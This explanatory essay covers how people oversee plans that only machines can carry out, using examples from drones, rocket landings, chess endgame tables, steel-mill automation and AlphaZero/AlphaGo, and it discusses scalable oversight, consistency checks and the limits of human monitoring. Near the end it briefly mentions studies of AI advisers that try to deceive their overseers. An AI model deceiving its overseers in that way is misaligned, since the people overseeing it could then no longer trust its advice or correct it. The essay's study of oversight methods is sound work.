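# Overseeing AI plans that no human could carry out

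## What it means to oversee a plan no person could carry out

Some plans work only when a machine carries them out, because the steps are too fast or too precise for a person. Whoever must approve such a plan therefore cannot test it by carrying it out themselves. Engineers met this problem in aircraft and financial markets long before modern AI. It has become a central problem of AI safety because AI systems now take on long tasks with little supervision, and people still have to decide which tasks to allow.

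A racing drone is a small example. In April 2025, a drone running software from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi, flying two laps of eleven gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the neural network that flew it, which has three layers of 64 neurons, takes an estimate of the drone's position and motion, and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The fastest run lasted 16.56 seconds, or about 8,280 rounds of commands. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to what they see, and the network issues 100 rounds of commands in that time. Nobody on the team could have done the network's job for even one gate, but the team still had to decide which of its six trained networks would fly.

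In that story the team is the *overseer*, the person or group who must decide whether a plan may go ahead, continue or stop. The *executor* is whoever or whatever carries out the plan, here the network and the drone's sensors and motors. The flight is an *execution-dependent plan*, meaning it succeeds only if the executor is faster or more precise than a human can be.

Authority, rather than skill, makes someone an overseer. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) applies this to programming, where an AI agent may predict the consequences of a decision better than any engineer on the project and still not be entitled to make it. Some overseers also work closer to the action than others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes the radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient from the designer who watches the system drift over many patients and eventually retrains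 it. When a system issues 500 commands a second, no one can correct each one as the radiologist corrects a report. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the everyday example of the electronics that control a car's fuel injection, which run too fast for anyone to supervise while they work, so engineers set strict limits in advance. Manheim and Homewood hold that any form of oversight is worthless unless the overseer can detect failures, and most of the difficulty with execution-dependent plans comes from that requirement.

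### Three questions inside one approval

An overseer who approves a plan makes three judgments at once. The first is that the plan is *sound*, meaning that it reaches its stated goal when carried out as intended. The second is that it is *safe*, meaning that its effects are acceptable, including side effects and whatever happens if it fails partway. The third is that this particular executor can carry it out.

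The Delft team's results show that a plan can be a good way to get round an empty track quickly and still be unsafe on a shared one. The team's networks had trained to fly one drone against the clock, and they won the time trial. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, its drone, which had no means of detecting other aircraft, took off first, came round to lap the slower ones, and flew into a rival.

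Execution failed for a different reason when one network crashed in two of its seven flights. Hard manoeuvres pushed the drone's accelerometer past its limit, and the drone lost track of where it was. Bahnam and colleagues corrected the executor by changing how the drone estimated its own motion during those moments, and left the rule for flying the course unchanged. The same network finished all three flights with the correction and two of four without it. Seven flights are very few, but sensor data recorded during the crashes pointed to the same cause.

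An overseer can sometimes judge whether a plan is safe without predicting how its execution will go. Blackmore's *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets* describes how planners calculate the ellipse in which a vehicle has a 99% chance of landing, then choose a site where every point in that ellipse is safe for touchdown. For the first stage of SpaceX's Falcon 9 to land on a ship, the spread has to be 10 metres or less. The planners do not need to know where in the ellipse the rocket will land or what path it will take, but they still face a 1% chance that it lands outside.

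More often, people treat an approval as settling all three questions when it settles only one. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, observe that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its low-level details, while an operator who sees every action may miss the one consequential action among hundreds. A person may also understand why a plan's steps lead to the goal without being able to carry them out. In the terms that the AI pioneer Donald Michie applied to chess, such a plan is human-intelligible but not human-executable.

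### The arithmetic of exact execution

Suppose all 40 steps of a plan must be right, and the executor gets each one right with probability *p*. If its errors are independent and it cannot repair a mistake, the whole plan succeeds with probability *p*⁴⁰. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the same formula to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), rounded up. The last column below gives this number for *s* = 1/2.

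| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 40 steps | Step by which failure is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 7 |
| 99% | 67% | 69 |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 6,932 |

The plan is the same in every row. It is reckless for a person who succeeds at each step 90% of the time but sensible for a machine that succeeds 99.99% of the time, at least if the goal is worthwhile and failure is tolerable. An overseer who asks "would I attempt this?" is judging the plan by their own reliability instead of the machine's.

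A human trial run is hardly more useful. Suppose a careful person who gets each step right 90% of the time tries the plan ten times and fails every time. Ten failures were certain if the plan is worthless, but they still had an 86% chance of happening if it is perfectly sound, so the trial barely helps to tell which it is. A trial by the machine is much better evidence, but some plans can't be rehearsed. Blackmore notes that most landings must succeed at the first attempt or the vehicle is destroyed.

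The formula assumes that errors are independent and never repaired. Both assumptions fail in practice, and they skew its estimates in different directions. Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task that needed no planning. They gave each model a table that paired words with numbers, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. A mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first step but fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without intermediate reasoning. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later on, so the formula was too optimistic for them. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, and the best of those tested in 2025, GPT-5, managed 2,176 additions in a single turn while staying at or above 80% accuracy. *LEAD* (2026) also attributes many failures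 on long tasks to execution rather than to an inability to plan.

Correcting errors at each step makes a long plan more likely to succeed. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a language model compute MD5, a procedure that reduces a file to a short fingerprint, through a chain of 196 tool calls in which each depended on earlier results. A single wrong bit would make the fingerprint wrong, so individual operations were run several times and the most common answer was kept. As a rough illustration, an executor that is right 90% of the time has a 1.5% chance of completing a 40-step plan. If it does every step five times and takes the majority answer, it gets about 99.1% of steps right, and its chance of completing the plan rises to 71%. These figures assume that the five attempts fail independently, and repetition doesn't help if they share a misunderstanding.

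An overseer therefore needs a reliability figure for this executor on this kind of step, with the same checking it will have when the plan runs. A general impression that the machine is good at such steps is not enough, because observing a single step can't distinguish 99% reliability from 99.99%.

### Why a policy cannot be read through in advance

Under the formula, a drone flight with 8,280 rounds of commands, each 99.99% reliable, should go cleanly about 44% of the time. But the team's most reliable network, a slower one, completed 88.4% of its 43 flights, and most of the mishaps came from development work or hardware. The formula fails because no single command to the motors has to be exactly right. The next command comes two milliseconds later and is based on the drone's actual position, so small errors get corrected before they add up.

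The 40-step plan was a list fixed before the start, whereas the drone is following a *policy*, a rule that picks each step from what has just happened. Falcon 9 also lands this way. Its computer must work out a path from the rocket's current position to the landing pad in a fraction of a second, and a hardware failure may force it to do so several times on the way down. Engineers can't review that path before launch because it doesn't exist yet, but they can review the method that generates paths. Blackmore reports that researchers have developed methods for Mars landings that are mathematically guaranteed to find the best path in time.

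Without a guarantee of that kind, an overseer can't instead review everything the policy could do, because the number of possibilities grows too quickly with each step. If each of 40 steps can turn out in two ways, and the policy responds differently each time, there are about 1.1 trillion possible courses of events. Reading one per second would take about 35,000 years.

Games make the branching easy to picture. A *game tree* starts from the current position, with a branch for every legal move and further branches for every reply. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so two moves by each side produce around 1.5 million lines of play. A winning plan in chess has to be a policy, with an answer to each reply the opponent might choose. The single line printed in a newspaper column is one sample from that policy.

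A chess engine, or chess-playing program, cannot follow most branches to the end of the game either. It stops at some depth and gives each position it reaches a number, the *evaluation*, on a scale where one point is worth roughly one pawn. It then works backwards to the present position, assuming that each side always picks the move with the best number for itself. The result is an estimate. A score of +5 for White is a good reason to expect White to win, but it can be wrong and comes with no explanation.

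The drone learned its policy through *reinforcement learning*; no person wrote it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the *reward* after each, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring a higher total over time. Nobody tells the program which action was correct. The designers choose only the reward, which is their attempt to put the goal into numbers. Bahnam and colleagues rewarded progress along the track and passing through gates, and penalised crashing. They also needed an explicit penalty for failing to look at the gates. Changes in reward and training produced faster or steadier networks. The finished network consists of roughly ten thousand numbers, which would fit on a few dozen printed pages, but none of them corresponds to an instruction such as "slow down before the dive".

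The remaining option is to test a sample of the plan's branches. The Delft team ran each network through 100 simulated flights while varying the drone's physical properties by up to 30%. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were less reliable. The simulator did not properly model the errors in the drone's vision that caused some of the real crashes, so the tests missed some important branches even though they covered a great many.

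### Help for the overseer, and other kinds of evidence

When an AI system chooses its own steps and takes many of them, people can no longer approve each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges this and calls instead for human decisions at defined points, set according to how risky and how reversible an action is. But the person making the decision may still be unable to judge the work.

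*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, usually with help from other AI systems. Leike (2023) describes a simple version in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. One language model writes a body of code too large for a person to search for subtle bugs. A second model points to a suspect line and names an input that should make it fail, and the person checks that one claim. The approach relies on work being easier to check than to produce, just as a spectator can see who won a chess game without following the strategy. Leike grants that there are exceptions, and how widely the principle holds is disputed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

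Where nobody can repeat the execution, overseers have several other things to go on:

- Certificates: extra evidence, such as a proof, that lets someone check a result with far less work than finding it took.
- Consistency checks: tests for answers that cannot all be true, useful when nobody knows the right one.
- Track record: results from past runs, taken as evidence about the next one.
- Operating limits with a fallback: bounds enforced whatever the plan calls for, and a simple, well-understood controller that takes over near them.
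- Argument between AI systems: rival systems make and attack claims in front of a judge who is weaker than they are.

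## Chess wins that experts could not carry out

In 1977 two strong chess players repeatedly failed to win with a king and queen against a computer's king and rook. Chess writers had known since the eighteenth century that the side with the queen can win this ending, apart from a few special positions. Ken Thompson, a programmer at Bell Laboratories, had computed the best move for both sides in every position that these four pieces can form.

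The plan for winning is sound, a machine can carry it out without error, and anyone who can write a short program can verify it completely. Experts still could not carry it out, because it requires exact play for as many as 31 moves in a row. Speed was not the problem, since a chess player has minutes to think about each move.

### Solving the ending backwards

Searching forward is hopeless here, because even with only ten moves to choose from at each turn, a win lasting 31 moves would involve about 10⁶¹ lines of play. Thompson's insight, as Cox (2008) explains in *Play Chess with God*, was that these lines keep arriving at the same relatively few arrangements of four pieces. A program can therefore finish if it works through positions instead of sequences of moves.

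By a rough count, the endgame has few positions. Turning or mirroring a board without pawns does not change the game, so the program needs only ten squares for one of the kings. With at most 60 squares for the other king, 62 for the queen and 61 for the rook, there are about 2.3 million arrangements, or 4.5 million if the program also records whose turn it is. Some of these are illegal. Published figures for Thompson's table differ. The chess journalist Friedel (2018) gives 1.9 million positions in *How God plays chess*. Donald Michie put the number of entries at about 4 million in a report of October 1977, which van Emden and Vellino quote in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. Michie's figure is roughly double Friedel's, probably because it counts each arrangement twice, once with each side to move.

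Thompson's method, *retrograde analysis*, starts from finished games and works backwards. He explained it to Friedel in a parked car during a tournament in New Jersey. If White has the queen, it goes like this:

1. List every legal position.
2. Mark with 0 every position in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Take back one White move from each of these. Every position reached in this way gets a 1, because White can give checkmate at once.
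4. Take back one Black move from each position marked 1. The results are only candidates. A candidate gets a 2 if *every* legal Black move leads to a position that already has a mark.
5. Carry on in the same way, alternating between the two sides, until a round adds no new marks.

White and Black positions follow different rules because White needs only one good move, whereas a single escape is enough to save Black.

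The marks count half-moves, which are single turns by one player. A mainframe at Bell Laboratories took half a day to process the ending and marked more than 1.7 million of the 1.9 million positions. The highest mark was 61, which is 31 moves by White and 30 by Black. In many of the unmarked positions, Black can take the queen at once or exchange the rook for it. A maximum of 31 moves fits a table that treats winning the rook, as well as checkmate, as the end of the task, although Friedel's description starts from checkmates alone. The longest win takes 35 moves if counted all the way to checkmate. The play after White wins the rook is routine, since any club player can give checkmate with a queen against a bare king.

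Van Emden and Vellino credit Thomas Ströhlein with building such a table before Thompson did. Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis contained a complete one for at least one ending. Thompson's table became famous because people played against it.

### Checking the table one move at a time

An overseer has good reason to doubt a table that came out of half a day's computing in the 1970s. A small programming error could have put wrong marks on thousands of positions, and nobody could spot them by looking. But each mark has to agree with the marks one move away, and a second program can test that without knowing how the first one worked:

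- If a position has a 0, Black must be in checkmate under the rules.
- If White is to move and the mark is *n*, some legal move must lead to *n* − 1 and none to anything lower.
- If Black is to move and the mark is *n*, every legal move must lead to a marked position, and the highest of those marks must be *n* − 1.
- If White is to move and there is no mark, no legal move may lead to a marked position.
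- If Black is to move and there is no mark, some legal move must lead to another unmarked position, unless the game is already drawn because Black has no legal move and is not in check.

The simpler ending of king and queen against king gives a small example of the test. Black's king stands on c8, White's king on c6 and White's queen on h7, with Black to move. Black's only legal moves are to b8 and d8. If the king moves to b8, White gives checkmate with the queen on b7, and if it moves to d8, White gives checkmate with the queen on d7. The positions after Black's two moves should therefore each have a 1, and the checker needs to look at only those two entries to confirm that the original position should have a 2.

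If every entry passes, the whole table is right. From a position marked 61, White can move to one marked 60, and any reply by Black leads to 59 or less. The number falls at every turn until it reaches 0. From an unmarked position, Black can always stay among unmarked positions, so White cannot force a win. A person can follow this argument in a few minutes without playing through any winning line.

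A full check visits every entry, so it needs about as much computing as building the table did. Its advantage is independence, because somebody else can write the checking program, which needs little beyond the rules of chess, and the overseer can read it. A person checking one entry a minute would need more than seven years of continuous work to check 4 million. Sampling gives weaker assurance. If one entry in a hundred were wrong, 500 random checks would almost certainly find an error, but they would almost certainly miss a single bad entry in the whole table.

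The check also depends on both programs having the right rules. If they shared a mistake about how a rook moves, every entry could agree with its neighbours and the table would still be wrong. Endgame tables have a mild version of this problem. They leave out castling, a joint move of king and rook, because it almost never matters so late in a game. Erik Pogosyants composed a chess problem whose solution ends with castling, and a table revealed a second way to win it but did not show his own solution.

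Some endgame tables ignore the *fifty-move rule*, under which either player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. One table for seven pieces contains a forced checkmate in 549 moves. It is correct under the rules its programmers used, but in a tournament the opponent could claim a draw before the checkmate. FIDE, the international chess federation, allowed 75 moves for several endings in 1988 because tables had shown that fifty were too few, then restored the old limit in 1992. Checking a table shows only that its moves achieve the goal written into the program, so an overseer still has to compare that goal with the one they care about.

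### The masters against the table

The 1977 trial took place in Toronto at a meeting of IFIP, the international federation of computing societies. According to Michie's report, Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played the side with the queen against defensive moves taken from the table. They could not win, despite many attempts. Masters can ordinarily force this win against any human opponent, so the two men had good reason to be confident. But their experience came from games against people, who do not defend perfectly.

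Afterwards they wanted to know the main ideas of the defence. They could not learn this from Thompson or the program, because the table contained only positions and moves.

Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several-time US champion, played two longer games against the table. The first began from one of only two positions that need the full 31 moves. After 45 moves Browne saw that he would not finish before the fifty-move rule applied, and conceded a draw. He studied the ending, tried again later that month from a different position, and captured the rook on his fiftieth move, the last one the rule allowed. DavidMMIX notes in the online post *Browne v Belle* that the final 16 moves of that win depend on repeated *zugzwang*, in which a player who would be safe if allowed to pass has to move and give something up.

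The order of events in these stories is clearer than the dates, which do not all agree. Friedel remembers the table as dating from the early 1980s, but Michie was already describing it in October 1977. DavidMMIX places Browne's win in 1978, while other accounts have him playing in 1977.

Browne's draw was weak evidence against the plan, as failed human trials tend to be. He failed to win even though he had 14 more moves than a perfect player would have needed.

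The difficulty could be overcome, though. Peter Leko, later one of the world's best players, stayed at Friedel's house when he was 14 and told Friedel he could win with the queen. He tried against the computer and failed. At breakfast the next morning, Leko said he had found the method while lying awake in the dark, and he then beat the computer with flawless play. Friedel also got Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov to try the ending together, in a hurry, in a press room, and they failed. As late as 2006, in a game between the grandmasters Alexander Morozevich and Dmitry Jakovenko, the side with the queen had a winning position but only drew.

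### Michie's human window

Michie was interested in the question that Thompson could not answer for the two masters. A table of moves and the rules of chess both determine how to play the ending perfectly, but each is inadequate for a human in a different way. The rules fit on a page, and a person can easily check that a program has them right. But to win using only the rules, a person would have to follow moves and replies to the end of the game, and human short-term memory can hold only a few layers of them. The rules are therefore human-intelligible but not human-executable.

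The look-up table is the reverse. Van Emden and Vellino compare it to a telephone directory, in which anyone can find the current position and read off the move. At 400 entries to a page, it would fill about 10,000 pages. A patient beginner with those volumes could have won the position that Browne drew, but would have no idea why any of the moves worked, and some of them would look like mistakes to a master.

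Other ways of storing the same knowledge fall between the two extremes. A program can sort positions into types and assign each type a move. Or it can assign each type an intermediate goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge, and search only far enough ahead to reach that goal.

| What the program stores | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of chess, with a search to the end of the game | Yes | No |
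| Types of position, each with an intermediate goal | Yes | Yes, if there are few goals |
| Types of position, each with a move | Yes, if the types make sense to a player | Yes |
| Every position, each with a move | No | Yes |

Michie called the overlap the *human window*, a term in the subtitle of his 1982 paper, *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning. II*. He thought designers should find out, for each task, whether a window exists and then build the program to fit within it, so that an expert can monitor the program while it runs. Breaking a task into very small goals does not guarantee this, because a method with too many goals is still intelligible but impossible for a person to carry out.

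People can learn a version of the queen's win against the rook. The English grandmaster John Nunn, who studied endgame tables closely, divides it into four stages in *Secrets of Pawnless Endings*. White first brings the king forward and pushes Black's king towards an edge, then breaks down three defences in turn, with Black's rook on the fourth, third and second rank, or row, of the board. Beating the third-rank defence requires the hardest idea, moving the queen away from a square that seems to dominate the board, which Nunn thinks a player must know beforehand. The moves that people learn this way are not always the fastest, so a win that people can understand may use up more of the moves allowed under the fifty-move rule.

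Other wins may have no such version. In one ending of rook and knight against two knights, perfect play takes 262 moves. Cox quotes the chess writer Tim Krabbé, who found that a grandmaster understands those moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. An overseer could still approve the table after running the check on every entry, but could not notice, halfway through a game, that the program had begun to play badly.

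### Supervisors at a steel mill

Michie cared about this because people were already supervising machines they could not follow. His example was the Dutch steel company Hoogovens, which set out in the 1970s to automate a hot-strip rolling mill. Van Emden and Vellino retell the story from a 1977 article by Hedley Voysey in *New Scientist*. Such a mill squeezes a slab of hot steel through successive sets of rollers until it becomes a thin sheet. The steel speeds up as it gets thinner, so each set has to turn faster than the last, and an error in the speeds can stop the line at great expense.

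Human operators ran the mill at first. The company then handed control to a computer because accurate mathematical models of the process existed. When performance was still disappointing, it kept the operators on as supervisors who could override the computer if they suspected a malfunction. They could not understand what the line was doing under computer control, and they felt tempted to intervene when the system was running with the superior accuracy its designers had intended. After they had learned not to intervene, they failed to do so when intervention was necessary.

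Both failures follow from the same lack of information. Suppose healthy and faulty behaviour look equally strange to an operator, who intervenes in a share *q* of the strange moments. The operator then catches a share *q* of the faults and interrupts the same share of the healthy runs. Telling operators to trust the computer lowers *q* and telling them to be vigilant raises it, but neither instruction helps them tell faulty behaviour from healthy behaviour. Manheim and Homewood say any oversight requires this ability to detect failures.

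The account is second-hand and doesn't count wrong interventions or missed faults, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. The arrangement itself was widespread. Bainbridge (1983) found it ironic that designers may think of the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, yet still expect that operator to take over in abnormal conditions.

As a remedy, Michie proposed what he called a *conceptual interface*, a way for the program to describe its behaviour in concepts its supervisors already use. He suggested learning to build one with chess endings, because mistakes there do no harm and the right answers are available.

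### Advice that a weaker partner can follow up

Chess players now face a milder form of the supervisor's problem. Anyone with a phone can get recommended moves from programs that beat every human, but players who follow a recommendation often don't know what to do next. A grandmaster may also reject a recommended move. Van Emden and Vellino argue that just showing a stronger move to a grandmaster who already has a reasonable one in mind probably wouldn't persuade them, but explaining why it is stronger might.

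Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, turned this into a test that needs no explanations. A strong program plays until it is interrupted, and a much weaker player takes over. If the program has played in a *skill-compatible* way, the weaker player can still do well. A brilliant move counts as bad under this test if only a machine can follow it up.

The strong player to beat was Leela, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Consistency checks have exposed errors in Leela's judgement too, but it was far stronger than any other player in these experiments. The weak player was Maia, a program trained to imitate human moves at a chosen level. Most tests used a version that imitates players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. Hamade and colleagues put one strong and one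 weak program on each team and had the teams play two games:

- In *tag team*, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner makes it, and the two cannot consult.
- In *hand and brain*, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with a piece of that type.

They built three programs to take Leela's place as the strong partner. *Tree* searches ahead using only Maia's evaluations of moves and positions, so it evaluates the game much as its partner does. *Attuned* is Leela after further training on the two team games. *Expector* uses models of the other players to look two half-moves ahead, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning across the possible coin flips. Suppose one move gives the team an 80% chance of winning if the strong partner plays next for the team, but 40% if the weak one does.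 Another move gives 70% and 60%. Leela, which takes no account of its partner, would choose the first. Expector would choose the second, because its average is 65%, compared with 60% for the first.

All three scored above 50% in both games against teams led by Leela, counting a draw as half a win. Expector did best in tag team, with 66.5%, and Tree did best in hand and brain, with about 60%. In ordinary chess against Leela, without a partner, none of them scored more than 14%, and Tree scored 0.5%. Maia, also a weak player, did not get the same results when it took the strong partner's place, so being weak was not enough to make a good partner.

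Hamade and colleagues also measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In Expector's tag-team games, Leela's moves reduced it by 1.16 percentage points on average and Expector's by 1.37. But the moves of Leela's weak partner reduced it by 4.21 points, compared with 3.37 for Expector's partner. The improvement in the partner's moves was four times as large as the drop in accuracy from Leela's moves to Expector's.

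The scores overstate how well a partner can follow, though, because some of the gain came from laying traps for the weak player on the other side. Expector's moves increased that player's losses on the next turn. In hand and brain, Tree's choice of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse than they would have been without guidance, yet Tree had the best score in that game, apparently because its choices led the opponents into larger mistakes. An overseer who wants to know whether people can take over from a machine should therefore measure how well they play after taking over, since the team's overall result also reflects other things, such as the opponents' mistakes.

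The strong programs also needed an accurate model of their partner. When Expector used a general model of human play and was paired with 23 programs that each imitated one particular person, its median score fell to 53.3%, though it still clearly beat Leela's team with 18 of them. Attuned could not adapt to a weak partner that played in an entirely different style. The experiments included no human partners.

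The idea of an interruption still applies to other execution-dependent plans, where it means that the executor should stay in states from which its fallback, human or machine, can recover. This matters for safety if the plan fails partway, which a soundness check doesn't cover. The idea is of little use where no person could take over even for a moment, as with the racing drone, unless a simple automatic controller serves as the weaker partner. Being able to continue a plan also doesn't mean understanding it. Maia continued from Expector's moves without evaluating whether they were right.

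### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

We can widen the overlap between the machine and its human partner by making the machine play more like the human or by improving the human. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that people did not have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

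*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version, sets out the method in detail. When AlphaZero processes a position, its neural network produces thousands of internal numbers, called *activations*. The researchers assumed that a chess idea corresponds to a particular weighting of those numbers. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the idea is present.

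To find such weightings, the researchers compared lines of play. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many continuations and settles on one. If an idea explains why it preferred that line to a rejected one, the idea's score should be higher throughout the preferred line. If the idea is something to avoid, its score should be lower. The researchers had a computer find the weights with the smallest total size that met this condition against several rejected lines at once. Minimizing the total tends to set most weights to zero, which leaves a compact idea.

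They began with difficult positions, in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Most of the ideas they found were still useless for teaching, so they applied two filters:

- *Teachability.* They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where an idea mattered, trained it on examples of the idea, and tested it on new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
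- *Novelty.* They compared activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept an idea only if the patterns in AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Fewer than 2 in every 100 candidates survived both.

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each idea. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's calculated lines but no verbal explanation. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which can be converted to counts using the number of puzzles at each stage.

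| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster wanted to place a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where it provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The detour helps White, though it looks like a waste of time, because the pawn's advance leaves Black's king a little weaker. In one important line, this lets White sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without the detour, the same sacrifice loses. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained what was wrong with their own choice. On puzzles built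 around that idea, the grandmaster went from solving none of four to solving two of four.

A lesson on another idea, gaining space on the board without hurrying to win back lost material, did not work. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a similar one afterwards, because it seemed to let Black keep the extra material.

These numbers are very small. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle, and if each player were equally likely to get better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16 by luck. The new puzzles may also have been easier than the old ones. A more serious problem is that no comparison group of grandmasters practiced the same amount on unrelated AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues made that comparison when they taught the ideas to the neural network, and practice on the relevant positions helped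 it much more than practice on unrelated ones. Without the same test on people, we can't rule out that some of the improvement came from a general lesson, such as expecting AlphaZero to prefer space to material. The 2025 version describes the human study as preliminary and its result as a proof of concept, which seems about right.

### What teaching adds to an overseer's judgement

If a grandmaster did learn AlphaZero's ideas and then had to approve or reject its moves, the most obvious benefit would be fewer wrong rejections. An overseer who knows why a bishop might go to g5 for one move will not veto it as a blunder. That kind of knowledge would have helped the operators at the steel mill. The puzzle scores probably understate how much the training would help an overseer, because finding a move is harder than seeing its point once someone has shown it. The grandmasters' comments suggest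 that they could often follow AlphaZero's reasoning in positions where they had not found the move.

Catching bad moves is a different skill, and the study did not test it. A grandmaster's approval is evidence that a move is sound only to the extent that they approve sound moves more often than unsound ones. The lesson raised the four players' rate of choosing AlphaZero's move from 25% to 46%. If it also raised their rate of accepting AlphaZero's mistakes by the same proportion, their approval would be no better evidence than before. The players learned from AlphaZero's choices and were marked on agreeing with them, so an overseer trained this way could also learn any error that AlphaZero makes consistently. The filters would not prevent this, because they select ideas that are teachable and new, and a false idea can be both.

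The selection also limits how far the result applies to supervising AlphaZero. The grandmasters saw only ideas that a weaker network had been able to learn from examples. The basis for AlphaZero's other decisions may be much harder to teach, and an overseer has to judge those decisions too.

During his night of study, Leko tested his method against a table in which every entry is provably right, so beating it showed that he had understood the ending. The four grandmasters' agreement with AlphaZero shows only that they had come to think more like AlphaZero. Researchers could use the same tables for the missing experiment, which would test whether a program's lessons help people catch its errors. The tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, so researchers could collect positions in which a strong program throws away a win, mix them with positions in which it plays correctly, and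 ask grandmasters to accept or reject each move before and after lessons from that program. Useful lessons would make them reject more of the errors without rejecting more of the good moves. The experiment would still assume that the program teaches honestly, and other researchers have used chess to study advisers who try to deceive.

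## Errors in chess and Go programs stronger than any human

Nobody has a table of perfect play for a full game of chess, and one for Go would be even harder to produce. To judge whether a top program has just played a good move, people can consult expert opinion, the program's own numbers and the result of the game. In March 2016, these conflicted about a single move.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays in place unless the opponent captures it by surrounding it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players at the time hardly ever played so early. Commentators were baffled, and some thought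 the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo a few months before, told Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would have played it. AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose the move.

According to Google DeepMind, one of AlphaGo's neural networks proposes moves and another predicts the winner. The first began by learning from thousands of expert games, so the one-in-ten-thousand probability it gave Move 37 reflected human habits and was not a warning that the move was bad. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out that the move's estimated value must have been very high to outweigh such a low starting probability.

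After AlphaGo won the game, opinion shifted in favor of the move. Lee said it had convinced him that AlphaGo was creative and not just a machine for calculating probabilities. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, presents it as the sign that AI was ready for real scientific problems. Better evidence of the move's quality came later from KataGo, a stronger and freely available Go program. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere and then played the same move. But the two programs learned in similar ways, so they could make the same mistake.

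Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beyond Accuracy* that AlphaGo had not predicted Lee Sedol's 78th move in the fourth game, made an error soon afterwards, and lost its only game of the match. Commentators called the move brilliant. But Lee won because of both the move and the error, so the game doesn't show what would have happened after a correct reply.

### Judging a move by the result of the game

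Suppose a program wins 97% of games from some position if it plays the best move and 92% if it plays a slightly worse one. An overseer who considers both moves equally likely and then sees the program win should be 51% confident that it played the better one. Telling the two moves apart from results alone would take roughly 300 games with each.

A very strong program can blunder and still win by outplaying its opponent over the next hundred moves, so the result doesn't show the blunder. Match results are good evidence of how well a program plays on average against the opponents it meets, but poor evidence about any one decision.

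In a February 2026 article excerpted in Matovic's forum thread *Article* (2026), *MIT Technology Review* reported that even top Go players do not understand all of AI's moves. One of them described learning from AI as developing a gut feeling more than reasoning through each move.

### Proving an error without knowing the right answer

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a way to find individual mistakes that nobody is strong enough to recognise directly. The method needs a rule that if some inputs stand in a relation *P*, their true answers must stand in a relation *Q*. The tester finds inputs that satisfy *P* and runs the program on each. If the program's answers violate *Q*, at least one of them is wrong.

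For example, a team can't win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A forecaster who gives it only a 40% chance of surviving has made an error, even if nobody knows the true chances. Comparing the two numbers doesn't show which is wrong, and both may be.

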